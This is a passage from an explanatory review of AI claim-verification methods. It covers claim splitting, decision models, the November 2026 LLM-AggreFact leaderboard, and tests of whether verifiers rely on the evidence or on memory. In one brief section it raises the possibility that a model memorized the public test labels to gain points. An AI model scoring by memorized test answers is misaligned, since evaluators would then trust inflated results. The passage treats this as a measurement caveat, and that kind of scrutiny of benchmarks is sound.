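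They report that accuracy was 12 points higher on average than with four existing ways of splitting, on claims of two and four facts from the AI search engine Perplexity. Accuracy did not improve on ChatGPT's claims. For claims of four facts with retrieved evidence, it was 65.2%, compared with 80.9% to 88.7% for the other methods.

A change in leniency would explain both results. Several of the other methods score exactly 83.5% on ChatGPT's four-fact claims and repeatedly score 39.2% on Perplexity's. These identical scores suggest that the verifier was rejecting every claim. If so, 83.5% of ChatGPT's claims and 39.2% of Perplexity's are unsupported, and a method that accepts more claims would score higher on Perplexity's and lower on ChatGPT's.

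Magomere and colleagues later ran the same method on long chatbot answers. It accepted 94% of the supported answers but rejected only 8% of the unsupported ones. The finding about confidence may well be true, but the accuracy gain is weak evidence for it. Lu and colleagues also compared their method only with other ways of splitting claims, not with checking them whole.

### Giving each subclaim its own evidence

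In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) argue that splitting a claim helps only if each subclaim comes with its own evidence. They collected 399 multi-part rumors from Twitter, split them into 1,169 subclaims, and linked them to news articles published within two days of the event. Three PhD students labeled each subclaim as true, false or unverified and marked the passages that settled it.

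The language model Qwen3-14B then judged each rumor true or false, leaving out rumors that nobody had been able to verify. In every version it read the rumor and some evidence, and only the rest of the input changed.

| What the model received | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| All evidence, no subclaims | 0.564 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, all evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
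| Subclaims with predicted labels, all evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |
| Subclaims with predicted labels, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Subclaims without labels, all evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Subclaims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

Separate evidence gave a significant improvement over the unsplit rumors only when the model also received the correct label for every subclaim. Providing those labels comes close to giving the model the answer, and no real verifier has them. Without labels, separate evidence did worse than no splitting. With labels that Qwen3-14B predicted itself, the gain was 0.032, smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.036).

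Repeating all the evidence for each subclaim takes less work, but it did not reliably help even with correct labels. Without labels, it lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 on MMM-Fact, a large set of fact-checked claims, and made no significant difference on COVID-Fact, a set of health claims.

Akhter and colleagues' figures don't support their further conclusion that a cautious labeler, which often answers "unverified", does less damage than one that guesses wrongly. The cautious labeler led to an F1 of 0.584 with separate evidence, slightly below the 0.596 of the bolder one, and its results varied far more between runs.

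In this experiment, Qwen3-14B read all the subclaims and evidence in one prompt and combined them itself, whereas in the WiCE tests T5-3B scored each subclaim separately and a formula combined the scores. The MAX rule also selects evidence for each subclaim automatically, because each subclaim keeps the score of its best chunk. That could be why T5-3B gained from splitting without anyone marking passages for it. A verifier that reads the whole document at once doesn't need to select chunks.

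### Training the splitter

Magomere and colleagues kept the verifier fixed and trained the splitter. A 405-billion-parameter Llama model wrote about 13,700 example splits, and an 8-billion-parameter version learned to imitate them. Before splitting a sentence, the model had to pick out what could be checked, fill in missing context and note relations such as cause or time, the kind of information lost in the Murdoch example.

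The smaller model then went through reinforcement learning with a reward in three equal parts. One part covered the output format, one the quality of the subclaims according to another language model, and one the verdict. The verifier, the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck, gave each subclaim a probability, and the geometric mean of these became the probability *p* for the whole sentence. With a human label *y* of 1 or 0, the reward for the verdict was

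1 − (*p* − *y*)²

so a confident wrong verdict cost more than a hesitant one. The team compared several splitters in six tests: claims of two sizes each from ChatGPT and Perplexity, and two sets of full chatbot responses. VeriScore is an earlier method that extracts only statements that can be verified.

| Splitter | Average number of subclaims | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The method of Lu and colleagues | 1.7 | 65.9 |
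| FActScore prompt, 8 billion parameters | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| VeriScore prompt, 8 billion parameters | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| New prompt, 8 billion parameters, untrained | 7.8 | 69.2 |
| New prompt, 70 billion parameters, untrained | 8.2 | 71.3 |
| New prompt, 8 billion parameters, trained | 8.1 | 71.8 |

The splitters that produced very few or very many subclaims did worst, and those that produced about eight per input did best. Training improved the small model by 2.6 points, enough to match an untrained model almost nine times its size.

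The gain came entirely from the four tests with ChatGPT and Perplexity claims, which come from the same source as the claims used in reinforcement learning. On the two sets of chatbot responses, the trained splitter scored slightly lower than the untrained one (67.2 against 68.6 and 59.2 against 60.0). When the reward depended only on the format and the verdict, the splitter learned to produce fewer pieces, which helped on Perplexity's claims and hurt on one of the sets of chatbot responses. The trained splitter also outperformed an untrained one in five of the six tests with Seo and colleagues' verifier, so the training did more than adapt the splits to one verifier.

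Good splits beat bad ones by up to six points, but none of the tests included unsplit claims, so they don't show whether good splits work better than checking the claims whole.

### Part-by-part checking in GauntletScore

Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, tested a more elaborate version of the idea in November 2026. Their program breaks a claim into parts and sends each part as a closed question to two commercial models, Readers A and B. It also uses a third model, Reader C, unless the first two both rate the claim as supported with high confidence. It accepts a contradiction only if two readers agree on it, and it accepts the claim only if all its parts hold.

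On AggreFact-CNN, GauntletScore had a balanced accuracy of 76.45, while Reader A, which judged each claim whole, had 67.12. On WiCE, GauntletScore had 81.94 and Reader A had 85.84. The published rates for each label, converted to numbers of claims, show the reasons for these differences.

| Dataset | Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Wrong verdicts in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
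| AggreFact-CNN | GauntletScore | 476 of 501 | 33 of 57 | 49 |
| AggreFact-CNN | Reader A | 488 of 501 | 21 of 57 | 49 |
| WiCE | GauntletScore | 79 of 111 | 229 of 247 | 50 |
| WiCE | Reader A | 98 of 111 | 206 of 247 | 54 |

GauntletScore was stricter than Reader A on both datasets. On the news summaries, it caught 12 more unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 12 more supported ones, so the two made the same number of mistakes. Its balanced accuracy was still nine points higher because unsupported summaries are so rare. On WiCE, it made four fewer mistakes than Reader A, but its balanced accuracy was almost four points lower because supported claims are rarer there.

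Hobbs and Hinson had AI agents read a sample of the WiCE errors. GauntletScore had often rejected a fair paraphrase, or a claim that included a trivial detail missing from the page. Readers A and B had both accepted 9 of the 16 wrongly rejected claims in the sample when they judged each claim whole. For 8 of the 15 AggreFact-CNN claims that GauntletScore got right and Reader A got wrong, the right answer depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time and finding a single wrong detail.

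The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because the program also adds readers, votes and rules. On a sample of AggreFact-CNN, Reader C scored 75.0 when judging whole claims by itself, and GauntletScore scored 77.1. Much of the gain over Reader A may therefore come from consulting a third model.

### When splitting helps

The strictness comes from requiring every part to pass. If a verifier accepts a supported subclaim with probability *r*, and its errors are independent, it accepts a supported claim with *m* parts with probability *r*ᵐ. Reader A accepted 88% of WiCE's supported claims when it checked them whole. With 2.7 parts per claim, it would need to accept about 95.5% of supported subclaims to do as well after splitting. At 90%, it would accept only 75% of the claims, close to GauntletScore's 71%. A more forgiving rule, such as the harmonic mean, reduces this loss but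 also accepts more unsupported claims.

Splitting is therefore most useful with a verifier that judges single facts accurately but overlooks errors in longer claims, such as older checkers reading multi-sentence summaries or T5-3B trained on WiCE alone. It also helps verifiers that read a page in chunks. It helps little when a strong model reads a whole page and a one-sentence claim together, and it may make the model too strict. The choice also depends on which mistakes matter more. A company checking a regulatory filing may prefer a strict verifier, while a Wikipedia editor may not want to review dozens of sound citations that it wrongly flagged.

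Splitting can also help earlier, when a system is still searching for evidence, because a search for one fact is easier to phrase than a search for three. *MiniCheck* limits its advice against splitting to the check itself. Even where accuracy stays the same, separate verdicts show which part of a claim fails. For the Montreal sentence, an editor would learn that only the part about private operation needs fixing.

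## Large language models and the 2026 leaderboard

In 2023 GPT-4 judged single facts well but often misjudged whole claims. Kamoi and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the evidence sentences that WiCE's annotators had marked, with three worked examples in the prompt. Running such models on every chunk of every page was too expensive, so the test covered only 100 claims and 100 subclaims.

| Verifier | Claim accuracy | Claim F1 | Subclaim accuracy | Subclaim F1 |
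|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 32.0 | 39.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| T5-3B trained on ANLI | 74.0 | 61.8 | 85.0 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 92.0 | 91.1 |
| T5-3B trained on ANLI, then WiCE | 88.0 | 77.8 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| People (50 claims, whole page) | 92.0 | 83.3 | 94.4 | 94.4 |

GPT-4 scored within about two points of people on subclaims, a gap too small to distinguish from chance with 100 examples. It scored 11 points below T5-3B on whole claims, though T5-3B is a much smaller model, trained on 1,260 WiCE claims.

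GPT-4's 77% is also about what a program would get by rejecting all 100 claims, which is between 67% and 79%. GPT-4 accepted 18 supported claims and rejected 59 unsupported ones, while T5 accepted 21 and rejected 67. Since GPT-4 did worse on both kinds, a difference in strictness can't explain its lower score.

Small error rates on subclaims add up over a whole claim. A verifier that is right on 92% of subclaims gets every part right in about 80% of claims if its errors are independent, which is close to GPT-4's 77%.

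### Worked examples in the prompt

Seo and colleagues tested how much worked examples help newer models. They wrote nine examples, three for each of the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory", and gave the same nine to 12 language models. On the audited test items from all 14 benchmarks, o1's macro F1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7, the best result of any model. GPT-4o's rose from 83.3 to 87.3, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 67.2 to 73.9. With four other sets of nine examples, GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4, so the choice of examples mattered little.

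The examples also made the models stricter. Among the claims that Seo and colleagues had set aside as ambiguous, some had a document that was incomplete or only hinted at the fact. o1 accepted 87% of these without examples and 60% with them. Where the verdict depended on outside knowledge, its acceptance rate fell from 84% to 53%. The nine examples showed the model a different standard for such cases from the one it applied when it had only a short instruction.

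On WiCE, the examples raised o1's score from 85.2 to 90.0 and lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 91.1 to 85.4, while GPT-4o's was almost unchanged (83.1 and 83.3). The seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 88.9. Only 90 WiCE claims remained after the audit, so each verdict changes the score by about 1.1 points, and Claude's drop amounts to about five claims.

These scores of around 90 are not evidence that models had caught up with people. Seo and colleagues had removed vague and ambiguous claims, corrected labels that they and a language model agreed were wrong, and balanced the labels. People would probably also score higher on these claims than they did on the original ones.

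### Decision models

By November 2026, a new kind of system called a *decision model* led the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. It receives a text, a question and a list of allowed answers, and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing a reply. For claim checking, the text is the document and the claim, and the answers are "supported" and "not supported". *Can Multimodal Decision Models Classify Breast Ultrasound Images?* (2026) notes that users supply the possible answers with each request, whereas a traditional classifier's labels are fixed during training.

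Nimble, a family of decision models from Bespoke Labs, works in a simple way, according to *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026). Its prompt lists the allowed answers under short codes and stops where the answer should begin. Any language model assigns a score to every token that could come next. Nimble reads only the scores of the codes and adds no layers of its own. If the codes are A and B, with scores *z*ᴀ and *z*ʙ, the usual conversion to a probability is

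P(A) = e^*z*ᴀ / (e^*z*ᴀ + e^*z*ʙ)

Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 would give A a probability of 0.82. Other companies add an output layer. Clef, from the internet company Cloudflare, adds one to the language model Qwen3.8-27B. *XDecideBench* (2026) confirmed this by running both parts.

A decision model therefore resembles the NLI models of 2015 to 2020, which also read two texts and returned probabilities for a few labels. The main differences are that a decision model starts from a far larger language model, can read a whole page at once, and isn't limited to the labels of one dataset.

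*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports that TypeSafe's decision model Jev ranks answers to yes-or-no questions well, but its probabilities don't reliably fall on the correct side of 0.5. The leaderboard doesn't tune thresholds for each dataset, so it may understate how well such a model separates supported claims from unsupported ones.

Decision models are cheap because they don't write text and many are fairly small. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) puts the cost of checking 1,000 claims at about $0.05 for Jev and $8.93 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 187 times as much.

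### The leaderboard in November 2026

Hobbs and Hinson copied the published scores on 9 November 2026 and checked them again six days later. These are the six systems with the highest averages. All figures are balanced accuracy.

| System | Company | Parameters | Average of 11 datasets | WiCE | AggreFact-CNN | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 27 billion | 79.5 | 87.1 | 67.6 | 60.4 |
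| Clef | Cloudflare | 27 billion | 79.0 | 85.8 | 67.3 | 59.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 27 billion | 78.7 | 87.1 | 65.5 | 60.6 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | not listed | 78.7 | 83.9 | 67.2 | 59.9 |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | not listed | 78.5 | 82.7 | 63.9 | 60.2 |
| nimble-v4 | Bespoke Labs | 9 billion | 77.8 | 85.1 | 67.8 | 60.1 |

Their own GauntletScore, which checks claims part by part, averaged 79.51, level with the leader.

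Average scores have risen slowly. Bespoke Labs' earlier MiniCheck model averaged 77.4 on the same eleven datasets, two points below the company's nimble-v4-max. Scores on WiCE have risen more, from 80.4 for GPT-4 in the 2024 *MiniCheck* tests to 87.1 for the two best systems now.

Long claims are still difficult. The six leaders score about 17 to 22 points lower on AggreFact-CNN, whose claims are multi-sentence summaries, than on WiCE. Some of this gap probably comes from bad labels, since Seo and colleagues changed or removed many of the "unsupported" labels they sampled from AggreFact-CNN. On the audited sample, o1 with worked examples reached a macro F1 of 90.4.

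Long documents are also harder. Reader A, one of the two commercial decision models in GauntletScore, averaged 80.2 on documents under 200 words and 74.7 on documents of 800 words or more. The short and long documents come from different mixes of datasets, so length may not explain the whole gap.

General-purpose language models score close to the decision models. On a sample of 2,992 test claims, Reader C, the general-purpose model in GauntletScore, averaged 79.6 when it judged each claim as a whole, against 78.7 for Reader A. On the WiCE part of the sample, Reader C scored 80.7. Do Rosario and Atef compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev on 495 development claims, 45 from each dataset, and got 73.8 for Astra and 73.3 for Jev. They set Astra to low reasoning effort, and it did no internal reasoning on 407 of the claims. Higher effort raised its score only to 74.1, but the prompt still told the model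 not to show any reasoning. The result is better evidence of how Astra performs in a setup that uses little compute than of the best it can do.

Their figure for Jev is also more than five points below its leaderboard average, although the version is the same. The 95% interval for their sample, 68.5 to 77.9, doesn't include the leaderboard's 78.7. The development claims may be harder, or the way they worded the question may have suited Jev less well. Either effect would be larger than the difference between first and sixth place on the leaderboard.

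### WiCE results on one scale

Kamoi and colleagues published accuracy and F1, while the leaderboard uses balanced accuracy. The numbers of accepted claims worked out earlier are enough to convert the older results. T5-3B trained on ANLI and then WiCE accepted 97 of the 111 supported claims and 61 of the 247 unsupported ones, so it correctly rejected 186. Its balanced accuracy is

½ × (97/111 + 186/247) = 81.3

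For people, the published scores imply 10 supported claims accepted, 36 unsupported claims rejected and 4 errors of unknown kind. If *k* of the errors were supported claims that they rejected, their balanced accuracy was

½ × (10/(10 + *k*) + 36/(40 − *k*))

| Supported claims wrongly rejected (*k*) | Unsupported claims wrongly accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 95.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 91.6 |
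| 2 | 2 | 89.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 87.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 85.7 |

The next table puts the verifiers on the same scale. The leaderboard doesn't list separate counts for the six leaders, but Hobbs and Hinson give such counts for Reader A and GauntletScore.

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on SNLI, single sentences | 111 of 111 | 0 of 247 | 50.0 |
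| T5-3B trained on ANLI, chunks | 80 of 111 | 189 of 247 | 74.3 |
| T5-3B trained on ANLI, then WiCE, chunks | 97 of 111 | 186 of 247 | 81.3 |
| The same model with the annotators' sentences | 99 of 111 | 203 of 247 | 85.7 |
| GauntletScore | 79 of 111 | 229 of 247 | 81.9 |
| Reader A | 98 of 111 | 206 of 247 | 85.8 |
| Six leaders of November 2026 | | | 82.7–87.1 |
| People (50 claims) | 10 of 10–14 | 36 of 36–40 | 85.7–95.0 |

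Three of the six leading models (85.8, 87.1 and 87.1) score within the human range, near its lower end. The other three score 0.6 to 3.0 points below it. The best off-the-shelf NLI model scores more than 11 points below the range, so the older models score below people however the four human errors are split.

Whether people outscore the leaders depends on how the human readers' four errors split between wrong rejections and wrong acceptances. If the readers were equally likely to misjudge supported and unsupported claims, the most likely split would be one wrong rejection and three wrong acceptances. People would then score 91.6, at least 4.5 points above every leader. If all four errors were wrong rejections, the best two leaders would outscore people.

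Sampling error is larger than most of these gaps. With Reader A's counts, the 95% interval on WiCE is about plus or minus four points. The interval for people would be more than twice as wide, even if the split were known, because they judged only 50 claims. The data are consistent with the best verifier matching a careful reader or being several points worse.

The models compare less well with people on plain accuracy. Reader A was right on 304 of the 358 claims (84.9%) and GauntletScore on 308 (86.0%), while people were right on 92.0%. Both models' scores are still within the 81% to 97% interval for the human baseline.

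The T5 model scored 81.3, only 1.4 points below the lowest of the leaders, but it had trained on WiCE and so could learn the habits of that dataset's annotators. The leaders' scores come from a general test with no threshold fitted to WiCE. Three of the leaders match or beat the score T5 got when it was given the evidence sentences the annotators had picked, which suggests that having to find the evidence lowers their scores less than it lowered T5's.

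### Public labels and small gaps

The test labels of LLM-AggreFact are public, and WiCE's have been since 2023. Hobbs and Hinson can't rule out that one of their readers saw the labels in training, and Do Rosario and Atef have the same reservation about Jev and Astra. Hobbs and Hinson note that the problem applies to every system on the leaderboard. A model that had memorized even a few dozen WiCE labels could gain several points, and no one could tell from the published scores.

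The top systems' scores are also too close for their ranking to mean much. Hobbs and Hinson resampled the test claims 10,000 times and found a 95% interval of 78.47 to 80.53 for GauntletScore's average. That interval is about two points wide, while the five best published systems span only one point. During the test run, GauntletScore's average was 79.03 after the first 4,739 claims, rose to 79.89 and finished at 79.51, so it moved by nearly as much as the gap between first and fifth place.

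How the scores are averaged matters more than any of these gaps. In Do Rosario and Atef's sample, the same verdicts from Jev gave a balanced accuracy of 73.3 as the mean of eleven separate scores and 79.3 as a single score over all the claims pooled together.

### ExpertQA

All six leading models score between 59.0 and 60.6 on ExpertQA, the set of AI systems' answers to experts' questions. GPT-4 scored 59.2 on it in 2024, so two years of better models have made no visible difference. The test set has 3,702 claims, so a small sample can't explain the lack of improvement.

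The labels are a more likely explanation for the low scores on ExpertQA. Seo and colleagues discarded statements that were impossible to verify as written, then audited 50 supported and 50 unsupported claims. The audit left 57 supported, 29 unsupported and 14 ambiguous claims. With the ambiguous claims removed, o3-mini reached a macro F1 of 84.4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 83.0, both without worked examples. Language models helped choose which labels to review, which favors models, but a rise from about 60 to more than 80 is hard to explain by that alone.

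Without ExpertQA, nimble-v4-max would average 81.4 instead of 79.5. A verifier could also raise its average by matching any habits of ExpertQA's annotators, without getting better at judging whether a document supports a claim.

### Equal scores with opposite errors

Verifiers with the same balanced accuracy can make very different errors. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) reports an extreme case on ExpertQA, where GPT-4 Turbo and the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck had the same balanced accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck did nearly the reverse.

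The two models also flagged different claims. For each dataset, Godbole and Jia took the claims that at least one model rejected and calculated the share that both rejected. This overlap was below 50% on 5 of 14 datasets and below 65% on 9. A developer using one of these verifiers to study a chatbot's mistakes would therefore often study different sentences than a developer using the other.

In a more recent example, GPT-6 Astra and Jev tied on balanced accuracy in Do Rosario and Atef's test but disagreed on 15.2% of the claims. Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims (23.2%), and Astra accepted 28 (14.1%). Jev was right on 41 of the 75 disputed claims and Astra on 34, so Jev must also have accepted 25 more supported claims than Astra. A company that wants to keep unsupported statements from reaching its customers would have good reason to prefer Astra, although the headline scores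 are half a point apart.

Astra and Jev make different mistakes, so Do Rosario and Atef tried having Astra judge only the claims that Jev was unsure about. This combination scored 74.1 at about a third of Astra's cost. Sending the same share of claims to Astra at random worked just as well, so Jev's confidence did not help find its errors. The combination also accepted 19.2% of the unsupported claims, more than Astra alone.

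Godbole and Jia traced some of the errors to the kind of reliance on shared words that HANS had earlier exposed in models trained on MNLI. Verifiers often accepted unsupported claims that shared many two-word sequences with the document, and caught only about half of such claims in summaries and long answers. They also tended to reject supported claims that heavily paraphrased the document.

They also tested how cutting up documents affects verdicts by running the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck on whole documents and then on 500-word chunks with the MAX rule. On documents long enough to need cutting, it accepted claims less often with chunks. The effect was strongest when a claim's matching words were spread over several chunks. For such claims, more than 10% of verdicts changed from supported to unsupported in 8 of 11 datasets, while the opposite change stayed below 5%. This is direct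 evidence of the MAX rule's first weakness, that it misses support scattered across a page, and shows that the weakness affects modern verifiers as well as NLI-trained ones.

### Estimating how often a system is wrong

Many users want to know how often a chatbot or summarizer makes unsupported statements overall, and whether a new version makes fewer, more than they want a verdict on each claim. Godbole and Jia found that verifiers are unreliable for this too. On TofuEval-MediaS, a set of interview summaries, GPT-4 Turbo understated the room for improvement by 12.3 percentage points and the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck overstated it by 11.2, although the two had the same balanced accuracy. For whole summaries, where one bad sentence counts as a failure, the errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points.

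The cause is simple arithmetic. If a system's true share of unsupported claims is *e*, and a verifier accepts a share *r* of the supported claims and rejects a share *s* of the unsupported ones, the verifier will report an error rate of

*e* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × (1 − *r*)

The table applies this to the average rates that Hobbs and Hinson report. Reader A accepts 89.1% of supported claims and rejects 66.6% of unsupported ones; for GauntletScore, the rates are 81.9% and 77.2%, respectively. Real rates vary between datasets, so the table is only an illustration.

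| True share of unsupported claims | Share reported by Reader A | Share reported by GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.7% | 21.1% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 29.9% |
| 50% | 38.8% | 47.7% |

When 5% of claims are truly unsupported, most of the claims that either verifier rejects are supported. If a chatbot's true rate of unsupported claims fell from 20% to 5%, the rate measured with Reader A would fall only from 22% to about 14%.

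Comparisons between systems are somewhat more reliable. On the eight datasets with text from at least six systems, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of the system pairs and the larger MiniCheck misjudged 20%, either by finding a significant difference where the human labels showed none or by missing one that they showed. But no verifier put a system significantly ahead when the human labels put it significantly behind.

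Godbole and Jia also tried using human labels for one system to correct the larger MiniCheck's results on five others. Choosing the threshold that made the verifier's estimated error rate match the rate from human labels improved the estimates on all four parts of RAGTruth. On answers to questions, for example, the average mistake in the estimated error rate fell from 14.4 points to 3.4. Choosing the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, the measure that ranks systems on the leaderboard, made the estimates worse on all four parts, and the average mistake on answers to questions rose to 20.2 points.

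### Verdicts without the evidence

A model can also reach a correct verdict from facts memorized in training, without using the document. Kamoi and colleagues acknowledge that almost all recent language models were trained on Wikipedia. This is less of a problem on WiCE because every claim, supported or not, is a sentence from Wikipedia, so recognizing the sentence gives no clue to its label. A model that relied on memory would tend to accept every claim, but Reader A rejected 83% of the unsupported ones, so it must have used the cited page.

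On other datasets memory can raise scores. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested this by taking the evidence away:

1. A model reads a claim and a document, labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and cites the sentences behind its verdict.
2. The researchers delete the cited sentences and ask again.
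3. They repeat this for four rounds.

The test included only claims that the full document supports or refutes. A model that relies on the evidence should change its answer to "not enough information" once the decisive sentences are removed, so its accuracy against the original labels should fall to zero. The table shows results on FEVER.

| Model | Accuracy with the full document | Share of that accuracy left after one deletion |
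|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning on FEVER | 96.2 | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with and without the evidence | 95.7 | 1% |

The ordinary fine-tuned model had the highest accuracy, and it kept 89% of that accuracy even after four rounds of losing evidence. This is largely because it was trained only on claims with complete evidence and had never seen an example in which the right answer was "not enough information". For the last model in the table, Deng and colleagues added a copy of each training example without the evidence sentences and trained the model to abstain on it. This nearly eliminated the problem on FEVER and lowered accuracy by half a point. On Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about the climate that neither model had trained on, the model trained to abstain scored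 74.9 and the ordinary model scored 84.5. Some of the ordinary model's lead may have come from remembered facts.

The figures for the other models probably overstate their reliance on memory. Documents often repeat a fact, so a model that cites one of two sufficient sentences can correctly keep its verdict after the researchers delete the cited one. GPT-4o-mini cited only 70% of the sentences that FEVER's annotators had marked, so evidence often remained after the first round of deletions. It still kept 22% of its accuracy after the fourth round, which is harder to explain by repeated facts.

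Deng and colleagues did not test WiCE or any of the decision models that lead the leaderboard. FEVER's claims are single facts, many about famous people and films, and a model is more likely to have memorized these facts than the minor details in a typical WiCE claim.
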